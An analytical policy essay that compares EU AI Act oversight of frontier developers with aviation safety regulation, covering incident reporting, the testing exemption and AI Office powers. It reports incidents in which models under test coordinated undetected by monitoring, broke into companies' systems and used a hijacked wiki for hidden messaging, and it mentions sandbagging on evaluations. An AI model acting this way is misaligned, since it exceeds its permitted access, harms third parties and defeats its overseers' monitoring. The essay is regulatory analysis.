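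Accounts conflict over how the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach. Brando Benifei, a lead European Parliament negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them about their incidents (Foo, 2026, for Reuters), and Euractiv later reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the breach under the AI Act.

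The officials' account is the better evidence because they were describing what their own institution had received. OpenAI did notify the AI Office directly, but the Commission hasn't published the notification, so outsiders have to rely on officials for its timing. The order of public disclosures is clearer. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion about a week before OpenAI said whose models were responsible.

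The date of the incident and the date on which OpenAI became aware of it both matter for the Code's five-day limit. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis of the Black Hat account for the German think tank cep, Küsters writes that the models under test had been coordinating with one another and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect this. The coordination came to light about two months later because of an unrelated outage. A company that notices an incident late gets a later deadline, so poor monitoring breaks no reporting rule.

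Aviation deadlines also start when someone becomes aware of an event, but several people usually see it. Two people reported the near collision over Switzerland in 2013, and a warning system also detected it, so the authority would have heard about it even if one of them had said nothing. When a model under test goes wrong, often only the developer and the victim can see it, and the victim may not know where the attack came from.

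The Code partly allows for this. Signatories must look for incidents in media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases, and must tell users and other outsiders how to report one. The AI Office also has complaint channels open to the public and to companies that build on a model. These measures help most once someone has identified which company's model is involved.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported about the other cases

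Anthropic announced on 30 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure (Fortune, 2026), that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

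Anthropic's position with the AI Office is less clear than OpenAI's. The officials mentioned a briefing on 31 July, which may not have been a formal incident report. If the Act applied to the tests and the breaches were serious, Anthropic had to submit a first report on each within five days of learning that its models were involved. A conversation with officials would not have been enough, because the Code specifies what a first report must contain.

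A third case concerns RubyGems, an online registry where programmers publish and fetch software. Independent security researchers wrote in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

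Euractiv's headline presents the report as required by EU rules, but the article notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. By OpenAI's account, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt that does no damage is a near miss, which the Code doesn't require a company to report separately. OpenAI would have had to report only if the attempt had caused a serious breach and the research exemption did not apply. In aviation, the company's doubt about what had happened would be a reason to report and investigate, because the reporting duty covers what could have followed.

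In the fourth case, there was no clear duty to report the incident. For two months, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's leaders had known for weeks before making any statement.

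Sources contradict each other on whether OpenAI reported the incident. The Next Web, relaying Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report but would not give the date. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both accounts seem to be based on the same comments, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The Next Web's account is more specific, because it also quotes Regnier as remaining in contact with OpenAI "beyond the incident report", but it is unclear which is right.

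Whichever it was, it is doubtful that there was a duty to report it, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. The Next Web observed that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences. In mid-September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting such cases sooner, and disclosed several more. Aviation requires this kind of reporting, but OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases it covers.

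### Does the AI Act apply to a model under test?

Most of these reporting duties depend on whether the AI Act covers the model involved. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

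Küsters concludes from the exemption that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, which apply to providers of models already on the market. He calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that some lawyers also thought the exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach.

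One of several replies relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that attacks an actual company is certainly operating in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, so a court would have to read it generously for this argument to succeed.

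The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, made a stronger reply by pointing out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, whose provider has a duty to report serious incidents. The exemption covers work on a model before it reaches the market, and it is hard to see how that could include a model already on sale. OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model did most of the damage. But the Code's reporting period begins when a signatory's model is involved and led to the harm "directly or indirectly", so a smaller contribution might be enough. The same test would apply to each Claude model in Anthropic's cases.

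The Commission has offered a third route, telling MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing at both companies, might itself count as placing the model on the market. It said it would judge each incident separately. Recital 97 of the Act gives this some support. It exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights, and under it models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But testing is one of the most purely internal uses of a model. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

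Recital 115 also calls for reporting when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, which suggests that the legislators had more than released products in mind. But recitals explain the articles of an EU law and can't override them. The Code is firmer, since signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic commit to reporting serious incidents along the entire model lifecycle. That commitment can't extend the scope of the Act, though it would be awkward for either company to argue that it had never expected to report an incident during development.

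Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued for coverage based on the Act's purpose, telling MLex that nobody should read it as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes a middle position, that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be. The released-model argument points to the same result. If OpenAI had tested only unreleased models that day, the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same, but the best ground for requiring a report would have disappeared.

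Lagodinsky thought legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption were read broadly. In his view, the risk arises when the technology becomes available, whether or not a company has launched it.

Aviation has no such gap for aircraft that a manufacturer is still developing. EU reporting law exempts some experimental aircraft built in very small numbers, but it covers prototypes of airliners intended for sale, and aircraft designers and builders are among those who must report. Küsters makes a similar comparison, noting that independent accident investigation covers test flights as well as certified operations.

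A crash in the United States shows why investigators want to know about test flights. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet that the FAA had not yet certified crashed during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the planned take-off speeds were too low and that Gulfstream had not properly investigated two earlier test flights on which the aircraft had rolled unexpectedly. Nobody was hurt on either flight, and an AI developer could keep similar near misses during development to itself.

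Until 2026, AI tests, unlike test flights, posed no obvious danger to the people taking part. A company testing a model in a closed environment could reasonably believe that the worst result was a bad score, and the exemption in Article 2(8) reflects this. The summer's incidents have made that belief much harder to hold.

Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents during testing. Guidance would be quickest, but it couldn't change the wording of Article 2(8), and a court might not follow it. Amending the Act would take longer but could remove the doubt altogether.

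The Commission may have to choose an interpretation sooner than that. By early December it had requested information from both companies and was still assessing their replies. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings in December or January. They suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would then focus less on late or missing reports, but it would still depend on whether the Act covers a model intended only for internal use.

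## Does the AI Office accept a framework as an aviation authority accepts an SMS?

An EU airline may not carry paying passengers until an aviation authority has examined and accepted its SMS. A developer that signs the Code sends its framework and Model Report to the AI Office, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply. If the AI Office finds a problem, it has to act while people are already using the model.

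### Getting a certificate

EU authorities assess an airline's SMS when it applies for its air operator certificate and don't accept the SMS separately. Under EASA's guidance, airlines should apply at least 90 days before their first planned flight. Under point ARO.GEN.310 of Regulation 965/2012, the authority issues the certificate only after verifying that the applicant meets the rules. The certificate has no expiry date, but the airline keeps it only while it follows the rules and gives inspectors access.

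EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) gives inspectors a method for grading a management system. An inspector works through the twelve ICAO elements and some additional EU requirements, and decides which of four grades each feature has reached. Each grade builds on the one before. EASA grades features of the whole system, but a single rule, that both pilots calculate the take-off speeds separately, can illustrate how the grades differ.

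| Grade | Meaning | The double calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The company has documented the feature | The manual contains the rule |
| Suitable | The feature fits the company's size and complexity, and the risk of its work | Crews receive the final weight early enough to calculate twice |
| Operating | Staff use the feature and it produces an output | An observer in the cockpit sees both pilots calculate |
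| Effective | The feature achieves its purpose and improves safety | Fewer aircraft take off at the wrong speed |

EASA describes what Present, Operating and Effective look like for each feature, but not Suitable, because that depends on the airline. The airline has to convince the authority that its version of the feature is suitable.

Inspectors need different evidence for different grades. On an EASA form, a safety policy is Present if it contains the right commitments and the accountable manager has signed it, which an inspector can check by reading the policy. It is Effective if the accountable manager clearly understands it and is fully engaged in carrying it out, which an inspector can learn only by talking to the manager.

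Before the authority issues a certificate, every process must be Present and Suitable. Inspectors can assess much of this at their desks, because an airline that hasn't started flying has little to show them except documents. Its processes must be Operating by the end of the first oversight cycle, and an inspector who later finds one that isn't should record a breach. If a process operates but isn't effective, EASA does not treat this as a breach, and the inspector may only suggest improvements.

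An airline with a new certificate has therefore shown that it has a plausible system on paper, and EASA doesn't claim more than that. On the web page for its *Management System Assessment Tool*, which it updated in 2023, the agency tells inspectors that a company can comply with the rules without being safe, and that they should not use the tool as a checklist.

### Surveillance after the certificate

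Once the airline is flying, the authority has to audit and inspect it within a planning cycle of at most 24 months, under point ARO.GEN.305. Some inspections can be unannounced. The authority must also meet the accountable manager during each cycle.

The length of the cycle depends on how well the airline performs, so although an airline doesn't have to make its SMS effective, it gets fewer audits if it does. The authority can shorten the cycle if safety gets worse. It can extend the cycle to 36 months if, during the previous 24, the airline identified hazards and managed risks effectively, controlled all its changes, received no findings of the most serious kind and corrected every other fault on time. Under EASA's tool, all processes should also be Operating and four should be Effective: hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change, and compliance monitoring.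 An airline that also has an approved system for continuously reporting its performance to the authority can get 48 months.

Inspectors sort breaches into two levels under point ARO.GEN.350. A level 1 finding is a significant breach that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight. The authority must then immediately prohibit or limit the activity, and it can suspend or revoke the certificate until the airline fixes the problem. Having no accountable manager is always a level 1 finding, and so is refusing inspectors access after two written requests.

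Level 2 covers breaches that could lower safety. The authority initially gives the airline no more than three months to correct the breach, and can extend the deadline if it agrees to a correction plan. If the airline doesn't produce an acceptable plan or misses the deadline, the authority raises the finding to level 1.

Suppose inspectors find that second pilots are copying the first pilot's figures at two airports because the weights arrive late. This would probably be a level 2 finding. The airline would have three months to get the weights earlier or solve the problem another way. If it did nothing, the authority would have to limit some of the airline's flying, perhaps its departures from those two airports.

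Under point ORO.GEN.130, airlines also need approval before they change the scope of their certificate, their lines of responsibility and accountability, or their safety policy. They can make other changes themselves, using a procedure that the authority has approved, and notify the authority.

### What a signatory sends, and when

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer doesn't have to apply for the Commission's agreement before it continues training.

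The Code then requires the signatory to confirm, or formally adopt, its framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. Under Measure 1.4, the signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. In the tightest case, a company confirms its first framework on a Monday, gives the AI Office access the following Monday and releases the model the Monday after, so the AI Office has a week to read the framework. Most signatories have already released models under the Code, so the AI Office will receive their frameworks much earlier.

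The Model Report matters more for any particular release, but the AI Office may have no time to read it beforehand. Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office access by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version that includes its reasons for going ahead. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete risk assessment.

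No measure in the Code provides for approval of either document, so the AI Office doesn't have to respond, and a company can't treat the Office's silence as consent. The framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to release a model. A company could meet this requirement by writing that outsiders have no influence.

A signatory that changes a risk tier only has to tell the AI Office, whereas an airline needs approval before it changes its safety policy.

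If the AI Office applied EASA's grades to these documents, it could establish that most processes are Present and form a view on whether they are Suitable. For example, it could read the rule for escalating serious alerts but couldn't tell whether staff follow it. The Model Report gives better evidence about testing, because test results show that the company's evaluation process is Operating. The AI Office would know less about processes that produce no evidence in a Model Report, such as internal reporting of mistakes.

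Older models are a further gap, because providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers under the Act, designed to escalate and backed by fines.

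| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary; to demand risk reduction, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern |
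| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For intentional or negligent breaches, including misleading answers and refusing access to a model |

The Scientific Panel, whose independent experts advise the AI Office, can prompt an evaluation by issuing a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. Before requiring measures, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

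An aviation authority has a range of powers similar to the Commission's, from requesting records to taking away the certificate. But it must act immediately on a level 1 finding, whereas the Commission may choose whether and when to use each of its powers. The Act also has no equivalent of a level 2 finding, which carries a standard deadline and an automatic consequence for missing it. Article 56 calls for regular monitoring of whether signatories achieve the Code's objectives but sets no interval.

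Another difference is that Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no explicit power to enter a company's offices or question its staff, though it can test the model itself. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, gives it such powers over large online platforms. Employees may still talk to the AI Office voluntarily, and the company must answer written questions truthfully. But an aviation inspector can visit a hangar and ask a mechanic what happens when a part is missing, and much of the evidence that an SMS is Operating and Effective comes from visits like that.

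The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission's answer to providers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice. The Office had been holding these discussions with developers since 2025 and said it would intensify them after August. It said it would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

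Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories of the Code can expect increased trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to give more detail. Aviation authorities also supervise trusted companies less. But an airline has to earn a longer oversight cycle with two years of good results, whereas a developer gets some of the same benefit by signing the Code.

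### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

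These are sensible questions, and two of them concern whether the company listens to outsiders and monitors its own product. But an aviation inspector would also ask who is accountable, how staff report mistakes and what the internal auditors found last year. Virkkunen mentioned none of those subjects, though the full questionnaires may cover them.

Not every developer received one of the first requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was already in close dialogue with some developers. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports her saying in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. It isn't clear whether the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic went out in August or later. Constantin, summarising a Euronews report, writes that both had voluntarily handed over documents after that summer's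 incidents and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. If so, the AI Office moved from dialogue to formal requests when dialogue failed, as it had said it would.

In November the Commission then asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed in response, as Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had discussed the same subject, along with loss of control and AI that improves itself, at a special meeting on 9 October (European Commission's *AI scientific panel*).

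Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The next day a Commission spokesperson said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By early December, though, the Commission had publicly used only the first of its powers, the request for information, and had not opened formal proceedings over the incidents.

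Staffing limits how much further the AI Office can go. In a parliamentary reply before its enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen said the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

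Forty people may be enough to supervise perhaps a dozen companies, since three or four specialists could get to know one company well. But they also have to read a Model Report for each major release, follow up incidents, and evaluate models whose developers have far more staff and computing power. Evaluation requires access to the models, and The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get it for some, including Anthropic's Mythos.

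### Boeing's accepted SMS

Boeing is an example of how much an authority's acceptance of an SMS can prove. No rule required American aircraft manufacturers to have an SMS until 2024, but Boeing had agreed to build one in a 2015 settlement with the FAA. The FAA accepted the commercial aircraft division's SMS in 2020.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety culture at manufacturers to which the FAA delegates some of its work. A panel of 24 experts spent about a year reviewing Boeing. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, ran surveys and held over 250 interviews. Their February 2024 report contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

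The panel found that Boeing's SMS procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, which is roughly what an inspector would need to grade them Present. But Boeing had not structured the procedures so that all employees understood their role in the system. Procedures and training were complex and kept changing, which confused staff. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and that some people at every level were unaware of the company's safety metrics. On EASA's scale, much of the system would have had difficulty reaching Operating.

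The panel had almost finished its work when a door plug, which covers an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX on 5 January 2024, minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair rivets. Nobody recorded that it had been opened, so nobody checked that the bolts had been put back.

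In June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing and refitting parts. It also found that Boeing's SMS was inadequate and had lacked formal FAA oversight. It said the FAA had contributed because its audits had not made Boeing deal with repeated faults in the same removal process.

The FAA therefore failed at surveillance more than at acceptance. An SMS that existed mainly on paper in 2020 might have become a working one if inspectors had followed up. Later checks found problems quickly. In a six-week audit after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on how it built the 737 MAX, The New York Times reported.

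The case is a limited test of acceptance, because the compulsory rules for airlines didn't cover Boeing's SMS, and a compulsory system might have received closer attention. It still shows that an authority can accept an SMS that has the right documents even though many of the staff don't know how to use it. Anyone who reads a good framework from an AI developer is in a similar position to the FAA, but with less information.

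The authority's other powers mattered more after the door plug came off. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and later that month it refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production beyond 38 a month. It could do this at once because Boeing needs its permission to build and deliver airliners. The AI Office could ask a developer to withdraw a model, but developers do not need its permission to release one.

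### Should a developer need permission?

One argument for reviewing developers later, without requiring a licence, is speed. EU authorities can take up to two years to complete one cycle of audits, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. Another is that some hazards appear only in use. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that safety concerns keep emerging in operation even after the most rigorous assessment, and that the methods for predicting them work less well for new kinds of technology. A regulator that used its 40 specialists for approvals would have less of their time for finding these hazards.

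The AI Office would also have to decide what counts as Suitable. Aviation inspectors can compare an airline with hundreds of others, but nobody knows yet which risk tiers or safety margins are right for AI. If the AI Office approved the wrong ones, companies could defend them by pointing to the approval. A small office under pressure from companies waiting to launch might also approve whatever looked complete, much as the FAA accepted Boeing's documents.

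The opposing argument is that without a licence requirement, the company itself accepts the system. It writes the criteria for acceptable risk, decides whether its model meets them and chooses the release date. The November open letter to EU leaders asked the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to removing a model from the market. Virkkunen told the European Newsroom, a network of news agencies, that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. A licensing authority could make that decision itself.

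Much of the disagreement is about who bears the consequences of delay. An airline that sends poor evidence has to wait for its certificate, so it has every reason to answer quickly and fully, whereas a developer can keep selling its model while the AI Office asks again. The trouble over access to Mythos would have been much shorter if Anthropic had needed the AI Office's agreement before selling the model in Europe. Once anyone can download a model's weights, a recall comes too late.

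A licence would not have to slow every release. Aviation authorities certify an airline as an organisation and don't approve each flight. Similarly, an AI regulator would approve a developer's framework once, and then only important changes to it, such as new risk tiers or a different person in charge. At Anthropic's rate of about three versions a year, a dozen companies would produce about three dozen a year, many with only minor changes. A staff of 40 could probably review those, but doing it properly would leave little time for other work. Legislators would have to amend the Act first, because it gives the Commission no power to delay a release.

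The AI Office could copy more of aviation's system without a new law. It could set its own schedule of reviews, publish grades like EASA's, which are not legally binding, and tell each signatory how its processes rate. Site visits and staff interviews are harder to copy, but a developer could offer them to help address a systemic risk during a structured dialogue under Article 93. The Commission could then make that offer binding.

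## What rules lie beneath an SMS in aviation, and what lies beneath one in AI?

When EASA's inspectors grade an airline's SMS, they can assume that somebody has already checked the aircraft's wings, engines and software against a detailed code. The AI Office can assume much less when it reviews a signatory's framework, because no law sets a minimum strength for a model's safeguards.

### What an airline inherits

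An airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft until an authority has certified its design. In the EU, large aeroplanes must meet the CS-25 code, which covers areas such as wing strength and cockpit warnings. The factory needs its own approval and must show that it can build every aircraft to the certified design. Boeing's missing door-plug bolts were a production failure of the kind this approval is meant to prevent. Pilots need licences and regular checks, and operating rules set fuel reserves and limit working hours. An EU airline pilot may fly no more than 900 hours in a calendar year.

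An SMS can tighten these rules but not relax them. If the safety office finds that pilots are exhausted after 800 hours, the airline should reduce their flying. If it concludes that they would be fine at 1,000, the pilots must still stop at 900.

According to the National Academies, risk management in an airline's SMS "largely serves as an extension of the earlier hazard analyses" from certification. Among manufacturers, US rules in the eCFR require an SMS only from those that hold, or are applying for, certificates for their designs or production.

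### One aircraft system, from hazard to inspection

A thrust reverser redirects a jet engine's airflow forwards to help slow the aircraft after landing. In May 1991 one opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok. FAA's *Unwanted In-Flight Thrust Reversal of Turbojet Thrust Reversers* (2024) explains that the reversed air disrupted the flow over the wing and the crew lost control. All 223 people on board died.

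Boeing had shown in flight tests that a 767 remained controllable with a reverser open, but it had tested at low speed with the engine idling. The Lauda reverser opened at high speed, with the engine at climb power. In its criteria for checking aircraft already in service, the FAA (2022) says it may not have fully considered the effects of in-flight deployment in earlier certification programmes.

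A manufacturer now has two main options. It can show that the aircraft can fly on and land safely with a thrust reverser open, or that the reverser won't open in flight. Airliners with two large engines have less control to spare than early jets, so their manufacturers may have to take the second option. They then have to satisfy paragraph 25.1309 of CS-25, the general rule for aircraft systems.

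It starts by classifying the failure. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* links the severity of a failure to how often it may happen:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little extra work for the crew | No fixed limit; may happen during each aircraft's life |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | About 1 in 10 million |
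| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit is based on past accident rates. Historically, operational and airframe problems caused about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems were responsible for about a tenth of those. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all system failures together is one in ten million flight hours. EASA then assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divides the limit equally between them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

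The manufacturer can't show this by testing. To be 95 per cent confident, it would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a thousand years with a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Instead, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reverser can open in flight only if a valve fails and a lock is already broken. The valve fails once in a million flight hours. The lock breaks twice in a million hours, but nobody knows until a mechanic checks it. With a check every 500 hours, the chance that the lock is broken never rises above about 1 in 1,000 (500 × 0.000002). Multiplying that by the valve's one in a million gives one in a billion per hour, which just meets the target. With a check every 5,000 hours, the risk could reach ten times the target.

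Besides the multiplication, EASA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Two failures count as one if they could have a common cause, such as damage to a wire that controls both the valve and the lock. For a hidden failure like the broken lock, the manufacturer must also show that adding another safeguard would be impractical.

The 500-hour check can then become a compulsory maintenance task, fixed at certification, so the airline's managers can't decide that a check every 5,000 hours is good enough. The airline's SMS monitors whether mechanics do the check on time and whether locks break more often than the manufacturer predicted.

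### Where aviation can't calculate a probability

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't give it a failure rate as they can a lock. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls for "development assurance" of complex systems, which means planned, systematic work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors.

The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels by what could happen if it went wrong. Level A, for software whose faults could cause a catastrophe, has 71 objectives. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and must show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Level D has 26 objectives and Level E has none.

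Aviation therefore also relies on evidence about process when it can't calculate a probability. But an inspector has a specific list to check, which is longer for more severe failures. An engineer can also read the code and find the lines that implement a requirement, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers in a frontier model.

Emergency slides and exit lights are another exception to the general rule. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for the FAA to define suitable scenarios for a probability calculation, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

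### The Code's technical minimums

Samwald and colleagues put the Code's most prescriptive requirements in two appendices, one on evaluations and one on security.

Appendix 3 requires full evaluations to accurately measure what they set out to measure, predict how the model will behave outside the test, and give the same results when repeated. Its suggestions include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and recording how the test environment differs from the real world. The last of these addresses the mistake in Boeing's reverser tests.

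Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must give the model tools like those it will have in planned products. They must use at least state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly.

Appendix 3 sets standards for the test but doesn't define a "large enough" sample. If a model fails at an attack 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 failures out of 300, the upper limit is about 1 per cent. A signatory might reasonably use either sample, and the Code doesn't specify what success rate would be too high.

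Appendix 4 looks more like an airworthiness code. CS-25 specifies the gusts that a wing must withstand, and the Code similarly describes the attackers that a signatory must resist. These attackers are roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start without access to the company. Signatories must also protect against insiders and any other attackers they expect.

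The appendix then sets objectives, each with a method. To protect unreleased weights in storage and transit, for example, a company encrypts them with at least 256-bit security. It must recheck at least every six months who can access the weights, and run background checks on staff and contractors who might gain access. A company can use a different method if it achieves the same objective. EASA similarly publishes acceptable means of compliance, which a manufacturer may replace with its own.

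An inspector could check most of this list in a few days. But several items apply only "as appropriate", and the list concentrates on model theft and insider sabotage. It calls for isolated environments for running models, called sandboxes, to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. It doesn't specify how well a sandbox must contain a model that is trying to break into other people's computers, as models did in the summer of 2026.

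### A standard that moves

Elsewhere, the Code often relies on the phrase "state of the art". A signatory must meet this standard in its framework and in its methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Samwald and colleagues define it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best at the time.

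The advantage is that the standard rises without anyone amending the Code. If a company publishes a much better way of testing for hidden abilities, the others have to consider it. But nobody publishes the current state of the art as an official text. Aircraft manufacturers can look up the version of CS-25 in force when they applied for a certificate, whereas a signatory has to work out its obligations from recent research. It must also be able to justify its choice of practices to the AI Office. The companies have some control over best practice, since it depends on what they accept.

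A harmonised European standard could settle many of these questions, but none yet covers the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission's first request to Europe's standards bodies, in 2023, concerned high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

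International standards don't supply the missing rules either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, but a developer can earn a certificate under it without meeting any limit on what its models can do.

### What nobody can specify yet

Writing a version of 25.1309 for AI would be difficult even if every government wanted one.

| Step | Thrust reverser | Frontier model |
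|---|---|---|
| State its function | Slow the aircraft on the ground | Almost anything a user asks for |
| List the possible failures | Opens in flight, fails to open after landing, and so on | No complete list; people find new ones after release |
| Classify the severity | Catastrophic if it opens in flight and the crew can't control the aircraft | Depends on the user, the tools and the target |
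| Set a limit | One in a billion flight hours | No agreed limit, or unit to express it in |
| Show compliance | Combine the failure rates of parts | Test scores and arguments about what they mean |

The missing unit matters because a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day if a model held a billion conversations a day. A yearly limit would avoid that problem, but someone would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model and how often.

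Nobody can calculate the combined effect of several AI safeguards the way engineers can for the valve and the lock. Suppose two filters each miss 1 dangerous request in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss only 1 in a million. But if the same trick fools both, the second filter adds no protection against it, and people who want dangerous answers will look for such a trick.

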